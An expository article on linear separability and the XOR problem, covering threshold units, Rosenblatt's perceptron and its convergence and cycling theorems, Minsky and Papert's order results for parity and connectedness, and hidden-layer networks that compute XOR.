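# Linear separability and the XOR problem: what simple neural networks can compute and learn

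## What can a single threshold unit compute, and why not XOR?

Two sets of points in a plane are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them, with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In three dimensions the divider is a plane, and in higher dimensions it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A single threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, can sort its inputs into two classes only if the classes are linearly separable. It therefore cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, because no straight line separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0.

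*Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT on the limits of early learning machines, made the XOR problem famous, although most of the book concerns larger problems. A single threshold unit can't compute XOR, but a network with a few more units easily can. It is harder to determine how many units the many-bit versions need and whether training finds the right weights for them.

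### Threshold units and dividing lines

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. Two bits form four strings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions of two bits. For n bits there are 2ⁿ strings and 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions.

A threshold unit computes some of these functions. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a number wᵢ, the weight of that input, and adds up the products. If the sum exceeds a fixed number θ, the threshold, the output is 1; otherwise it is 0. The condition for an output of 1 is therefore

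w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced these units in 1943 as idealised nerve cells that fire when their incoming signals are strong enough.

With both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a two-input unit computes AND, since only the input (1, 1) brings the sum above 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the same unit computes OR. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the points where the weighted sum equals the threshold θ form a line. The unit outputs 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other. Changing the weights turns the line, and changing the threshold shifts it. In the sketch below, each corner is labeled with the function's output, and the backslashes trace a line that separates the 1s from the 0s.

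```
            AND               OR              XOR

x₂ = 1   0   \   1        1       1        1       0
                 \        \
x₂ = 0   0       0        0   \   1        0       1

        x₁=0    x₁=1     x₁=0    x₁=1     x₁=0    x₁=1
```

A single threshold unit can compute exactly the Boolean functions that are linearly separable, meaning that some line, plane or hyperplane divides the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. No line does this for XOR, so a single unit cannot compute it.

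With more inputs, the separable functions include majority votes, weighted votes and every test of the form "at least M of the n bits are on". "At most M" is also separable, using negative weights. "Exactly M" is not separable unless M is 0 or n. The smallest inseparable case is XOR, which tests whether exactly one of two bits is on. In the terms Minsky and Papert (1967) introduced in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, AND and OR have order 1 and XOR has order 2, because any weighted vote that computes XOR must include a feature that depends on both bits.

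### Two proofs that XOR is not separable

Suppose that some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold θ did compute XOR. Each of the four inputs then imposes a condition:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Adding the conditions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ. No numbers satisfy both. Minsky and Papert wrote out the same four conditions with the inequalities reversed, for the complement of XOR (the function that is 1 when the two bits agree). They considered the contradiction easy to show and left it to the reader.

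The other proof needs only the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), which is the midpoint between (0, 1) and (1, 0), where XOR is 1, and also between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where XOR is 0. A weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends. If a threshold unit computed XOR, the sums at (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both be above θ, so the centre's sum would be above θ too. But the sums at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both be at most θ, so the centre's sum would also have to be at most θ, which is a contradiction. The argument generalises beyond XOR. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them (for two points, the segment that joins them), and two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. For XOR, the hulls are the two diagonals of the square, which cross.

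*Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968), a chapter of *Perceptrons* also issued as a memo, gives an example that illustrates the problem. A fair coin toss sets one feature. A second feature copies the first for objects of one class and takes the opposite value for objects of the other. Each feature on its own is equally likely to take either value in both classes, so it carries no information about the class, but the two together determine it. In a weighted sum, changing a feature always moves the total in the same direction, whatever the value of the other feature. Here, the direction needed depends on the other feature's value.

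### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The weights for AND and OR above were found by inspection. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that would learn its own weights. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a design with three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a retina, and each is on or off depending on the light that falls on it. Association units each receive signals from a random selection of sensory units, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Response units receive signals from many association units and give the answer. Experience changes only the strength of the signals from the association units; the random connections from the sensory units stay fixed. The Mark I Perceptron, the hardware version that Rosenblatt's team assembled in 1959, had 400 photocells, 512 association units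 and eight response units, and electric motors turned the dials that set its adjustable weights.

Rosenblatt (1962) insisted in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model" rather than a piece of engineering.

The last stage of such a machine is a response unit, a threshold unit whose inputs are the outputs of the association units. If each association unit only passes on one sensory bit, both XOR proofs apply, and no amount of training will let the response unit compute XOR. If there is also an association unit that fires only when two particular bits are both on, the response unit can compute the XOR of those bits. The limit therefore depends on the features that the single layer of adjustable weights receives, and a perceptron with the right fixed features can compute XOR.

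### The learning rule and its guarantee

In the simplest of the 1958 models, an association unit gained strength with every impulse. The rule that became standard changes the weights only after a mistake. Two changes of notation make this rule easier to state. First, every example gets an additional input that is always 1. The weight on that input, w₀, equals −θ and replaces the threshold, so the unit compares its sum, called the score, with zero. Second, the target y is +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0.

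The rule begins with any weights and takes the examples one at a time. If the score has the same sign as the target, the weights stay the same. If the score has the wrong sign or is zero, the rule adds the input vector to the weights when the target is +1 and subtracts it when the target is −1. Each correction moves the score on that example toward the target's sign by the squared length of the input vector. It may also make the scores on other examples worse, so it is not obvious that the rule ever stops making corrections.

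If the data are linearly separable, the perceptron learning rule stops making corrections after a finite number of them. Rosenblatt's 1962 book contains a "Principal Convergence Theorem", and in the same year Albert Novikoff gave a short proof with an explicit bound. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) counts Novikoff's result among the early results of learning theory. Starting from zero weights, the rule makes at most (R/γ)² corrections, whatever the order of the examples, where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ, the margin, is the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest example.

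The proof bounds the length of the weight vector from below and above. Take a vector of length 1 that separates the data with margin γ. Each correction increases the component of the weights along this vector by at least γ, so after M corrections the weight vector has length at least Mγ. A correction happens only when the weight vector makes an angle of at least 90° with the signed example (the input vector times its target), so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length. After M corrections the length is therefore at most R√M. Together, the two bounds give Mγ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ (R/γ)².

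OR is a good test because the whole run fits on a page. With the constant input included, the longest input vector is (1, 1, 1), so R² = 3. The largest possible margin is 1/3, so the theorem's upper bound is 27 corrections. Starting from zero weights and taking the inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the rule makes nine corrections, the last in the fifth pass, and stops at w₀ = −1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2. With these weights, the unit outputs 1 when 2x₁ + 2x₂ > 1, which is OR.

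*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that the number of inputs does not appear in the bound. A small margin can still make the run very long, and someone watching a run that has not yet stopped cannot in general tell whether the data are inseparable or the margin is just small. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025), which proves the theorem in a computer proof checker, therefore classes the algorithm as a semi-decision procedure for separability, meaning that it halts if the data are separable and runs forever if they are not.

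### What the rule does on XOR

The first pass on XOR, with zero starting weights and the same order of inputs, goes as follows, with weights listed as w₀, w₁, w₂.

| Input x₁x₂ | Target | Weights before | Score | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 01 | +1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 10 | +1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 11 | −1 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

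On the first pass, the unit misclassifies all four examples, and the four corrections cancel exactly. The weights return to zero, so every later pass repeats the first. This is another proof that XOR is not linearly separable, because on separable data the corrections would eventually stop.

The cancellation restates the midpoint argument. Each correction adds a signed example to the weights. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) states that separating weights exist if and only if the zero vector lies outside the convex hull of the signed examples. For XOR, the four signed examples add up to zero, so their average, which lies in the hull, is the zero vector.

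A threshold unit can get three of the four XOR inputs right (one that computes OR fails only on 11), but no set of weights in the table's cycle gets more than two. Minsky and Papert used the name "best planes" for the procedure that picks the weights with the fewest errors on inseparable data, and they knew of no practically efficient way to carry it out.

On XOR, the weights return to their starting point after a single pass, which is unusual. For inseparable data sets in general, the weights are only guaranteed to stay bounded. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (Chen and Welling, 2016) states that the length of the weight vector never exceeds its starting length plus a constant, which depends on the examples but not on the starting weights. The constant does not depend on the order of the corrections either. The sum of the corrections therefore stays bounded, so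 the average of the first T corrections shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/T.

This result, the perceptron cycling theorem, took several attempts to prove. Harks recounts that Nils Nilsson and Terry Beyer conjectured it independently, and that Bradley Efron gave an early proof in a 1964 technical report. Minsky and Papert then presented an argument in *Perceptrons*, but H. D. Block and S. A. Levin found a gap in that argument and published a rigorous proof in 1970.

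The theorem's name is slightly misleading, because the weights don't always cycle. With arbitrary real-valued inputs, they can move within their bounded region without ever repeating. With binary inputs, they must cycle if the examples keep coming in a fixed order. Weights that start as whole numbers remain whole numbers, and a bounded region contains only finitely many whole-number vectors. The same weights must therefore eventually recur at the same place in the order, after which the run repeats.

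### How rare separable functions are

Of the 16 functions of two bits, only XOR and its complement are inseparable. The other 14 are the two constants, the two inputs and their negations, and the four variants each of AND and OR that come from negating inputs. With more inputs, most functions are inseparable, according to the counts in *A000609*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

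| Inputs | Boolean functions | Linearly separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The encyclopedia lists the number of linearly separable functions for up to nine inputs. With nine inputs, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of the roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ Boolean functions are separable.

The share collapses because a threshold unit has only n + 1 adjustable numbers, while a Boolean function has 2ⁿ free entries in its table. To turn this into a count, picture the space of all possible settings of the n weights and the threshold. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs cuts that space with a hyperplane, which consists of the settings at which the weighted sum for that input exactly equals the threshold. As long as the settings move about without crossing one of these hyperplanes, no output changes. The number of separable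 functions is therefore the number of regions into which 2ⁿ hyperplanes cut a space of n + 1 dimensions, and several mathematicians showed in the early 1960s that it is at most

2 × [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two inputs the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is exact. For three it gives 128, somewhat above the true 104, because many sets of four corners of a cube share a plane and some of the potential regions vanish. (Thomas Cover's counting theorem, which bears on what added features can do, covers points without such coincidences.)

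For six decades, it was uncertain how close the bound is to the true count for large n. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that the number of separable functions is 2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n), up to a relative error that vanishes rapidly as n grows. Xie also records a large language model's proof of a weaker form of the result. The base-2 logarithm of the count is about n² − log₂(n!) + 1, so specifying which function a threshold unit computes takes roughly that many bits, while specifying an arbitrary Boolean function takes 2ⁿ bits. For ten inputs, these are about 79 and 1,024 bits, so a Boolean function chosen at random has roughly a 1 in 2⁹⁴⁵ chance of being separable.

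Parity is one of the few functions in that enormous remainder that have a short description. The parity of n bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so XOR is the case n = 2. No threshold unit can compute parity for any n above 1. If all but two of the inputs are fixed at 0, the weights on the fixed inputs add nothing to the sum, so a unit that computed parity would compute XOR on the other two, which is impossible.

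Parity also changes whenever any one bit of the input changes, which makes it difficult even for methods that don't use weights and thresholds. Minsky and Papert considered a machine that stores every example it receives and answers each new query with the label of the closest stored one. On parity, this machine does worse than guessing, because the closest possible neighbours of an input differ from it in a single bit and so have the opposite label.

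## What did Minsky and Papert prove in 1969?

XOR takes up little space in Minsky and Papert's work. Their best-known theorems are about parity and properties of pictures, and many of these appeared in a 1967 paper, two years before their book *Perceptrons*. In the paper, they give the order of XOR in a single sentence, then use its complement as an "almost trivial" example to introduce a symmetry argument they need for harder functions. *Perceptrons* previews its main results in a twenty-page introduction that does not mention XOR. The coin-toss example in the book's chapter on linear separation is XOR, but the book does not call it that.

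Minsky and Papert's question came from the convergence theorem, which applies only if suitable weights exist. They found nothing in the large perceptron literature about when such weights exist for familiar properties of pictures, such as whether a drawing is all in one piece. Most of their theorems therefore concern what a weighted vote can represent under any choice of weights, rather than learning.

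### The machine and its restrictions

Minsky and Papert's perceptron takes as input a retina, a grid of n squares, each black (1) or white (0). A figure is a set of black squares. As in Rosenblatt's design, fixed features feed a threshold unit with adjustable weights. Here, each feature is a yes-or-no test of the figure.

If the features can be anything at all, there is nothing to prove, because one of them could be the desired answer and the threshold unit would only have to pass it on. The theory begins when the features have limits. The families that matter most here are:

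- order-limited perceptrons, in which each feature depends on at most k squares, which may lie anywhere on the retina;
- diameter-limited perceptrons, in which each feature depends only on squares inside a region of some fixed diameter, small compared with the retina;
- Gamba perceptrons, named after the Italian researcher Augusto Gamba, in which each feature is itself a threshold unit and may depend on every square.

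Minsky and Papert also list random perceptrons, which Rosenblatt's group studied most, and perceptrons with infinitely many features but only finitely many different weights.

The order of a Boolean function is the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute it using features that each depend on at most k inputs. The definition allows any number of features and weights of any size, so proving that a function has high order rules out even very large perceptrons whose features each depend on only a few inputs. A function of low order may still need too many features, or weights too large, for anyone to build the perceptron.

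The test "exactly M squares are black", which is not linearly separable, has order 2. Give every square the weight 2M − 1 and every pair of squares the weight −2, where a pair counts only if both its squares are black. A figure with s black squares then has the score

(2M − 1)s − s(s − 1) = M² − (s − M)²,

which reaches M² only when s = M. With two squares and M = 1, this is XOR.

### Why masks are enough

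A feature on k squares can be any of 2 to the power 2ᵏ functions, which are too many to reason about easily. The positive normal form theorem reduces them to masks. A mask is a feature that is 1 only when every square in a chosen set is black, so it is the product of those inputs. According to the theorem, every Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of masks in exactly one way.

To find the sum, write one term for each input on which the function is 1, chosen so that the term is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. For XOR the terms are x₁(1 − x₂), which covers the input (1, 0), and (1 − x₁)x₂, which covers (0, 1). No two terms are ever 1 together, so their ordinary sum equals the function. Multiplying out the brackets removes the negations and leaves only products of inputs:

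x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The recipe works for any Boolean function, and the sum it produces is unique. Suppose two different sums of masks always agreed. Their difference would be a sum of masks that is 0 on every figure. On the blank figure only the constant term counts, so its weight must be 0. On a figure with one black square, only that square's mask is left, so its weight must be 0 too. The same reasoning applies to pairs, triples and so on, so every weight is 0 and the two sums must be the same.

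A feature that depends on k squares expands into masks on those same squares, none of them with more than k. Anyone who wants the order of a function therefore only has to consider masks. (Since a mask is a product, later authors treat the order as the degree of a polynomial.)

### Averaging over symmetries

Even with masks alone, there may be a vast number of weights, one for each mask. Minsky and Papert used symmetry to remove most of the freedom in choosing these weights. Here they used the complement of XOR, which is 1 when two bits agree. Suppose a threshold unit with weights α and β and threshold θ computed this function. Swapping the two bits never changes the function's value, so a unit with the weights swapped would compute it too. Adding the conditions on the two units shows that a third unit, with both weights equal to the average γ = (α + β)/2, would also compute it.

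The third unit's score depends only on s, the number of bits that are on. So γs − θ would have to be positive at s = 0, zero or negative at s = 1, and positive again at s = 2. The graph of γs − θ is a straight line, which cannot fall and then rise.

Minsky and Papert concede that this argument is more complicated than writing down four inequalities, but it generalises. Suppose that every permutation in some group (a set of permutations of the squares closed under combination and reversal) leaves a function's value unchanged and turns each available feature into an available feature. The group invariance theorem then states that if any weights compute the function, it can also be computed with weights that are equal for any two features whenever a permutation in the group turns one into the other.

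The proof takes an average, as in the two-bit case. If the perceptron accepts a figure, it also accepts every rearranged copy, so all the copies score above the threshold and so does their average. If it rejects a figure, none of the copies scores above the threshold, and neither does their average. In both cases, the average equals the original figure's score under the averaged weights.

A geometric property should not depend on where the figure lies. One corollary is that, on a retina whose opposite edges join, the only tests of order 1 that meet this condition are whether the figure's area is above some limit and whether it is below one. Shifting the picture can carry any square to any other, so all the order-1 weights can be equal, and the score is then a multiple of the figure's area.

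### Parity has order n

Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so permuting them doesn't change it. Suppose a perceptron with masks on at most k inputs computes the parity of n bits.

1. By the group invariance theorem, all masks on j inputs can share a single weight, aⱼ.
2. If s inputs are on, the masks on j inputs that equal 1 correspond to the ways of choosing j of those s inputs. Their number is C(s, j) = s(s − 1)…(s − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in s.
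3. The score minus the threshold is therefore a polynomial P(s) of degree at most k.
4. Parity requires P(0) ≤ 0, P(1) > 0, P(2) ≤ 0 and so on up to P(n). The polynomial has to switch sides n times, and a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times. Hence k is at least n.

For three bits, suppose that masks on one and two inputs were enough. Then P would be at most quadratic, and every quadratic satisfies

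P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) = 0.

But parity makes P(3) and P(1) positive and makes P(2) and P(0) zero or negative. Every term on the left is then at least 0 and two of them are above 0, so the total cannot be 0. A mask on all three inputs removes the conflict. With it, three-bit parity has the normal form

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

which gives 1 with one input on, 2 − 2 = 0 with two, and 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 with three.

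The theorem also covers perceptrons whose features are not masks. To compute the parity of n inputs, such a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on all n. It would still fail if its features included the parity of every smaller group of inputs but none depended on all n.

### Every mask, with enormous weights

A perceptron that computes the parity of n bits from masks needs all 2ⁿ − 1 masks on one or more inputs, which is more than a million for 20 bits. If the mask on some set A of inputs were missing, we could switch off every input outside A. Every mask that involves an outside input would then be 0, and each remaining mask would cover only part of A. The perceptron would therefore compute the parity of the inputs in A with an order lower than the size of A, which contradicts the previous theorem.

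The weights grow just as fast. Minsky and Papert asked for a reliable machine, with a score above 2 when the parity is odd and below 0 when it is even. They proved that the average weight on masks of M + 1 inputs then exceeds 2^(M+1) in size, with a sign that alternates as M increases. In the three-bit case one can see why by writing S for the score of each input pattern. All the smaller masks cancel in the combination

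S(111) − S(110) − S(101) − S(011) + S(100) + S(010) + S(001) − S(000),

so it equals the weight on x₁x₂x₃. The four patterns with odd parity contribute more than 2 each, and the even ones never reduce the total. The weight is therefore more than 8, which is 2³.

Minsky and Papert called the effect of such weights on learning practically fatal. The perceptron rule changes a mask's weight by 1 at each correction, and only if the mask is on. The mask on all n inputs is on for only one pattern, the one with every input on. Starting from zero, the rule must therefore make at least 2ⁿ corrections on that pattern, which for 20 bits again means more than a million. Interference from the smaller masks makes the run far longer. The convergence theorem still applies, but its guarantee is very weak. If the features are all the masks, including the constant, the longest feature vector has squared length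 2ⁿ and the largest possible margin is 5^(−n/2), so the bound (R/γ)² on the number of corrections is 10ⁿ.

The weights also take twice as much memory to store as a plain list of all the even patterns. There are about 2ⁿ weights, and a uniform format has to allow n bits for each.

From examples like these, Minsky and Papert concluded that a convergence theorem guarantees no more than exhaustive search does. A physical machine has only finitely many settings, so it could eventually find the right one by trying them all. They thought a learning machine should be judged by how much faster it learns than that. They did not oppose learning machines, and they cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a case where adjusting weights worked because its features suited the task. In their view, "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure."

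The parity result is an exact theorem about masks, and a designer who knows in advance that the task is parity can simply supply a parity feature. But the result undermined the hope that a large stock of simple, general-purpose features would be enough for any task.

### Convexity is easy, at least in principle

*Perceptrons* is subtitled *An Introduction to Computational Geometry*, and it also covers properties that, unlike parity, people can see in a picture. Two of these, convexity and connectedness, both seem to be properties of a figure as a whole, so one might expect them to be about equally hard to detect by a vote among small features.

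Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is not convex if a point between two of its points is missing. A perceptron can therefore test for convexity with one feature for each pair of squares, which has the value 1 when both squares are black and the square midway between them is white. The figure is convex exactly when the features add up to less than 1. Each feature depends on three squares. Minsky and Papert presumed that order 2 would not be enough, but they did not prove it.

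They found low orders for several other properties. Solid rectangles aligned with the grid and hollow squares both have order 3. The outline of a complete circle needs no more than order 4. Three points determine a circle, so one can use a feature for each set of four squares on a common circle. The feature is 1 when three of the squares are black and the fourth is white. Symmetry about an axis chosen in advance needs only order 2, but they thought symmetry about an unspecified axis almost certainly had unbounded order.

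Minsky and Papert also warned against expecting these results to be useful in practice. The constructions take on the order of nᵏ features. The decision depends on whether a sum of very many terms is 0 or 1, so even a little noise can change it, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can make the method fail.

### Connectedness needs unbounded order

For connectedness, no single k works on retinas of every size. The proof uses a function that involves no geometry. Its inputs are divided into m boxes of 4m² inputs each, and it is true exactly when every box contains at least one input that is on. The one-in-a-box theorem states that this function has order at least m.

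The proof begins like the one for parity. Permuting the inputs within a box doesn't change the correct output, so averaging the score minus the threshold over these permutations gives a polynomial Q in the counts c₁, …, cₘ, where cᵢ is the number of inputs that are on in box i. If the perceptron has order k, Q has degree at most k. Q must be positive exactly when no count is zero.

With m variables, there is no single sequence of sign changes to count. Minsky and Papert made one by choosing a path through the possible counts. They set

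cᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², for t = 0, 1, 2, …, 2m.

At t = 1 the first box is empty, at t = 3 the second, and so on through the odd values of t. At even values of t every count is the square of an odd number, so no box is empty. The largest count is (2m − 1)², which fits in a box of 4m² inputs. Each count is quadratic in t, so along this path Q becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. Q must cross the threshold 2m times, so 2k is at least 2m, and k is at least m.

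To apply this to pictures, we can use a grid of 2m + 1 rows with 4m² squares in each. The odd-numbered rows are all black, and each square in the rows between them can be black or white. The sketch shows two small figures of this type, with # for black.

```
  connected      not connected

  ########         ########
  ..#.....         ..#..#..
  ########         ########
  .#...#..         ........
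  ########         ########
```

The figure is connected exactly when every free row has at least one black square connecting the rows above and below it. A perceptron of order k that recognises connectedness could therefore solve the one-in-a-box problem at the same order, which requires k to be at least m. On a large enough retina, m can be arbitrarily large.

An order-2 perceptron already fails on a much smaller case, with three free rows of four squares. The figure is connected if the rows contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, but not if they contain 3, 3 and 0. Both figures have six black squares in the free rows, six pairs of black squares in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. After averaging, an order-2 perceptron has only one weight for each of these three counts, so it gives both figures the same score.

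David Huffman suggested a direct argument from parity to connectedness. One can draw a switching network that is connected exactly when an even number of its switches are on, so a perceptron that recognised connected drawings would also compute the parity of the switches. But the drawing grows exponentially with the number of switches, so this argument only shows that the order increases like the logarithm of n. The one-in-a-box theorem gives the cube root of n, and a note that Minsky and Papert added in proof raises this to the square root.

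Minsky and Papert could construct cases on a torus, a retina whose opposite edges join, in which the order is proportional to n. They report that on a torus of 100 by 100 squares, connectedness requires features that each depend on many hundreds of squares, so it makes little sense to call the features local. Chapter 5 of the book also contains a more general theorem, that the only topological properties of bounded order are those that depend on just the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

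Parity and connectedness are not hard for an ordinary program. A program that reads the inputs one at a time can compute parity by storing its position and a single bit. For figures with reasonably regular boundaries, Minsky and Papert also described an algorithm for connectedness that stores only two positions. It scans the picture in order and follows each boundary it meets. If it returns to its starting point on the boundary without passing a square from earlier in the scan, it has found a second piece. Minsky and Papert suspected that both properties were inherently serial, and that this was why no simple vote among independent tests could capture them, but they had no general theory of which computations are serial.

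### Four figures and a hidden XOR

Diameter-limited perceptrons can't recognise connectedness either, and the proof uses only four pictures. Each shows three long horizontal bars, with a short upright at each end joining the middle bar to the top or bottom bar.

```
   X00            X01            X10            X11

+--------+     +---------     ---------+     ----------
|        |     |                       |
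+--------+     +--------+     +--------+     +--------+
                        |     |              |        |
----------     ---------+     +---------     +--------+
```

In X00, both uprights join the middle bar to the top bar, so the bottom bar is disconnected. In X11, both join the middle bar to the bottom bar, so the top bar is disconnected. In X01 and X10, one upright joins the middle bar to the top bar and the other joins it to the bottom bar, so the whole figure is connected.

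The bars can be made so long that no feature depends on both ends. If X00 has score S, changing its left end adds a, and changing its right end adds b, then making both changes adds exactly a + b, because no feature is affected by both. The perceptron must reject X00, so S is at most θ. It must accept X10 and X01, so S + a and S + b are both above θ, which makes a and b positive. Then S + a + b is also above θ, and the perceptron wrongly accepts X11.

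If the two ends count as bits, connectedness in these four pictures is the XOR of the bits, and the contradiction is the same one that prevents a single threshold unit from computing XOR. The same reasoning shows that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot tell whether a picture contains exactly one black square, because two squares far enough apart again act as separate bits. Minsky and Papert remark that this is the phenomenon from their two-bit example. An order-limited perceptron can recognize pictures with exactly one black square using order 2, because it can have a feature for every pair of squares, however far apart.

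Diameter-limited perceptrons can still detect a blank picture, compare an area with a limit, and recognize triangles. To recognize triangles, features that detect a corner get weight 1, and features that detect anything other than a corner, a straight edge or a uniform patch get a very large weight. A total below 4 then means that the retina contains a triangle or is blank. The same method works for rectangles if the features count only right angles, but not for squares, because equal side lengths cannot be detected locally.

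### Why AND can cost more than XOR

If two functions have orders k₁ and k₂, their XOR has order at most k₁ + k₂, so combining two low-order functions with XOR gives another low-order function. To prove this, we subtract each function's threshold from its score and multiply the two differences. The product is negative exactly when one function is 1 and the other is 0, provided neither difference is ever zero, which a small shift in the thresholds ensures.

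The guess fails for AND and OR. A counterexample for AND uses three equal-sized groups of inputs, A, B and C. One threshold unit can test whether more inputs are on in A than in C, and another can test whether more are on in B than in C, so both tests have order 1. The AND/OR theorem states that no fixed order is enough for the AND of the two tests as the groups grow. The OR of two order-1 functions can also have unbounded order.

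For the proof, let x, y and z be the numbers of inputs that are on in A, B and C. Averaging turns a perceptron of order k into a polynomial of degree at most k in x, y and z that is positive exactly when x > z and y > z. If order k were enough for groups of every size, a limiting argument would produce a single nonzero polynomial with the right signs for all positive whole numbers, though it might be zero at some of them. Let α = x − z and β = y − z. As z grows with α and β fixed, the term with the highest power of z dominates, and its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial f(α, β). This f must be at least 0 when α and β are both positive, and at most 0 everywhere else.

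No such f exists. The highest power of α in f is some αᴺ, multiplied by a polynomial g(β). For large positive α, f has the same sign as g(β), so g(β) must be at least 0 for positive β and at most 0 for negative β. If N is even, there is a positive β with g(β) > 0, and at that β a large negative α makes f positive where it should be at most 0. If N is odd, the same happens at a negative β with g(β) < 0.

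A function can have a high order and still be simple in the everyday sense. A person could carry out the A, B and C test by counting three piles and making two comparisons. The perceptron has no place to make each comparison before it combines the results.

### What they said about machines with more layers

A Gamba perceptron has such a place, because its features are threshold units. Minsky and Papert pointed this out in 1967 and gave constructions. Two features, one for each comparison, solve the problem that led to the AND/OR theorem. Parity takes about n features, each testing whether the number of active inputs exceeds some limit, and the same features with different output weights can compute any other function of that number. They also noted that a Gamba perceptron can recognise any class of figures if it has one feature for each figure in the class. Their 1967 paper thus contains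 the proof that one more layer of threshold units makes it easy to compute functions, such as parity, that order-limited perceptrons cannot.

Minsky and Papert's pessimism about these machines was conjecture. They were "quite certain" that the good results gave a misleading impression and that deeper geometric properties were still out of reach. They conjectured that the number of features needed for connectedness would approach the number of simple closed curves that one can draw on the retina. They also doubted that a Gamba perceptron could compute convexity with significantly fewer features than the order-3 machine. Their only general argument was that there are so many Boolean functions that most cannot have a small network of this kind. This is correct, but it does not show whether connectedness, or any other particular function, requires a large one.

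Minsky and Papert explained why they had no proofs about Gamba perceptrons. Order is no help once each feature may depend on the whole retina, and they had found no way to extend the averaging argument to the weights inside the features. They admitted that they did not understand such machines very well and were posing problems more than solving them. They expected Gamba perceptrons to do well at recognising printed characters, perhaps with cheap optical hardware, but very poorly at connectedness, symmetry and other abstract properties.

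Minsky and Papert kept to this position in chapter 13, the book's last. They again expected that a Gamba perceptron would need an enormous number of features for the hard geometric properties. They acknowledged that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units, but denied that this reduced the theory of computation to the theory of perceptrons. They valued the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a model of parallel computation, and saw no reason to think these virtues would carry over to machines with many layers. They judged the extension to more layers "sterile", but described this judgement as intuitive and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They also allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines.

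## How does a hidden layer compute XOR and parity?

One more layer is enough to compute XOR and parity, although Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help with the hard geometric properties. This hidden layer consists of the units between the inputs and the output. Unlike Rosenblatt's fixed features, these units have weights that a designer can set or a network can learn. All the networks in this section have weights chosen by hand, so they don't show whether training would find those weights.

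### XOR from three threshold units

XOR is 1 when at least one bit is on and the two are not both on. The first condition is OR. The second is NAND, the complement of AND. Both are linearly separable, so one threshold unit can compute each, and a third unit can compute the AND of the results. If [condition] stands for a unit that outputs 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the network is

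h₁ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1],
h₂ = [−x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1],
y = [h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2].

(For whole numbers, "at least 2" is the same test as "more than 1.5".)

| x₁x₂ | h₁ (OR) | h₂ (NAND) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two hidden units define two parallel lines across the square of inputs. The corners 01 and 10 lie in the strip between the lines, 00 lies below the strip, and 11 lies above it. The output unit returns 1 only for inputs in the strip.

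The output unit receives only h₁ and h₂, so its output depends only on where each input lands on the square of hidden values. The inputs 01 and 10 land on the same corner, which leaves one corner empty.

```
            inputs                    hidden layer

x₂ = 1    01      11        h₂ = 1    00   \   01 and 10

\
x₂ = 0    00      10        h₂ = 0     –       11

         x₁=0    x₁=1                h₁=0     h₁=1
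```

A straight line can split three points into any two groups if the points don't all lie on one line, and here the line for AND separates the two classes. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of university lecture notes, describes the hidden layer as a new coordinate system in which inseparable classes become separable.

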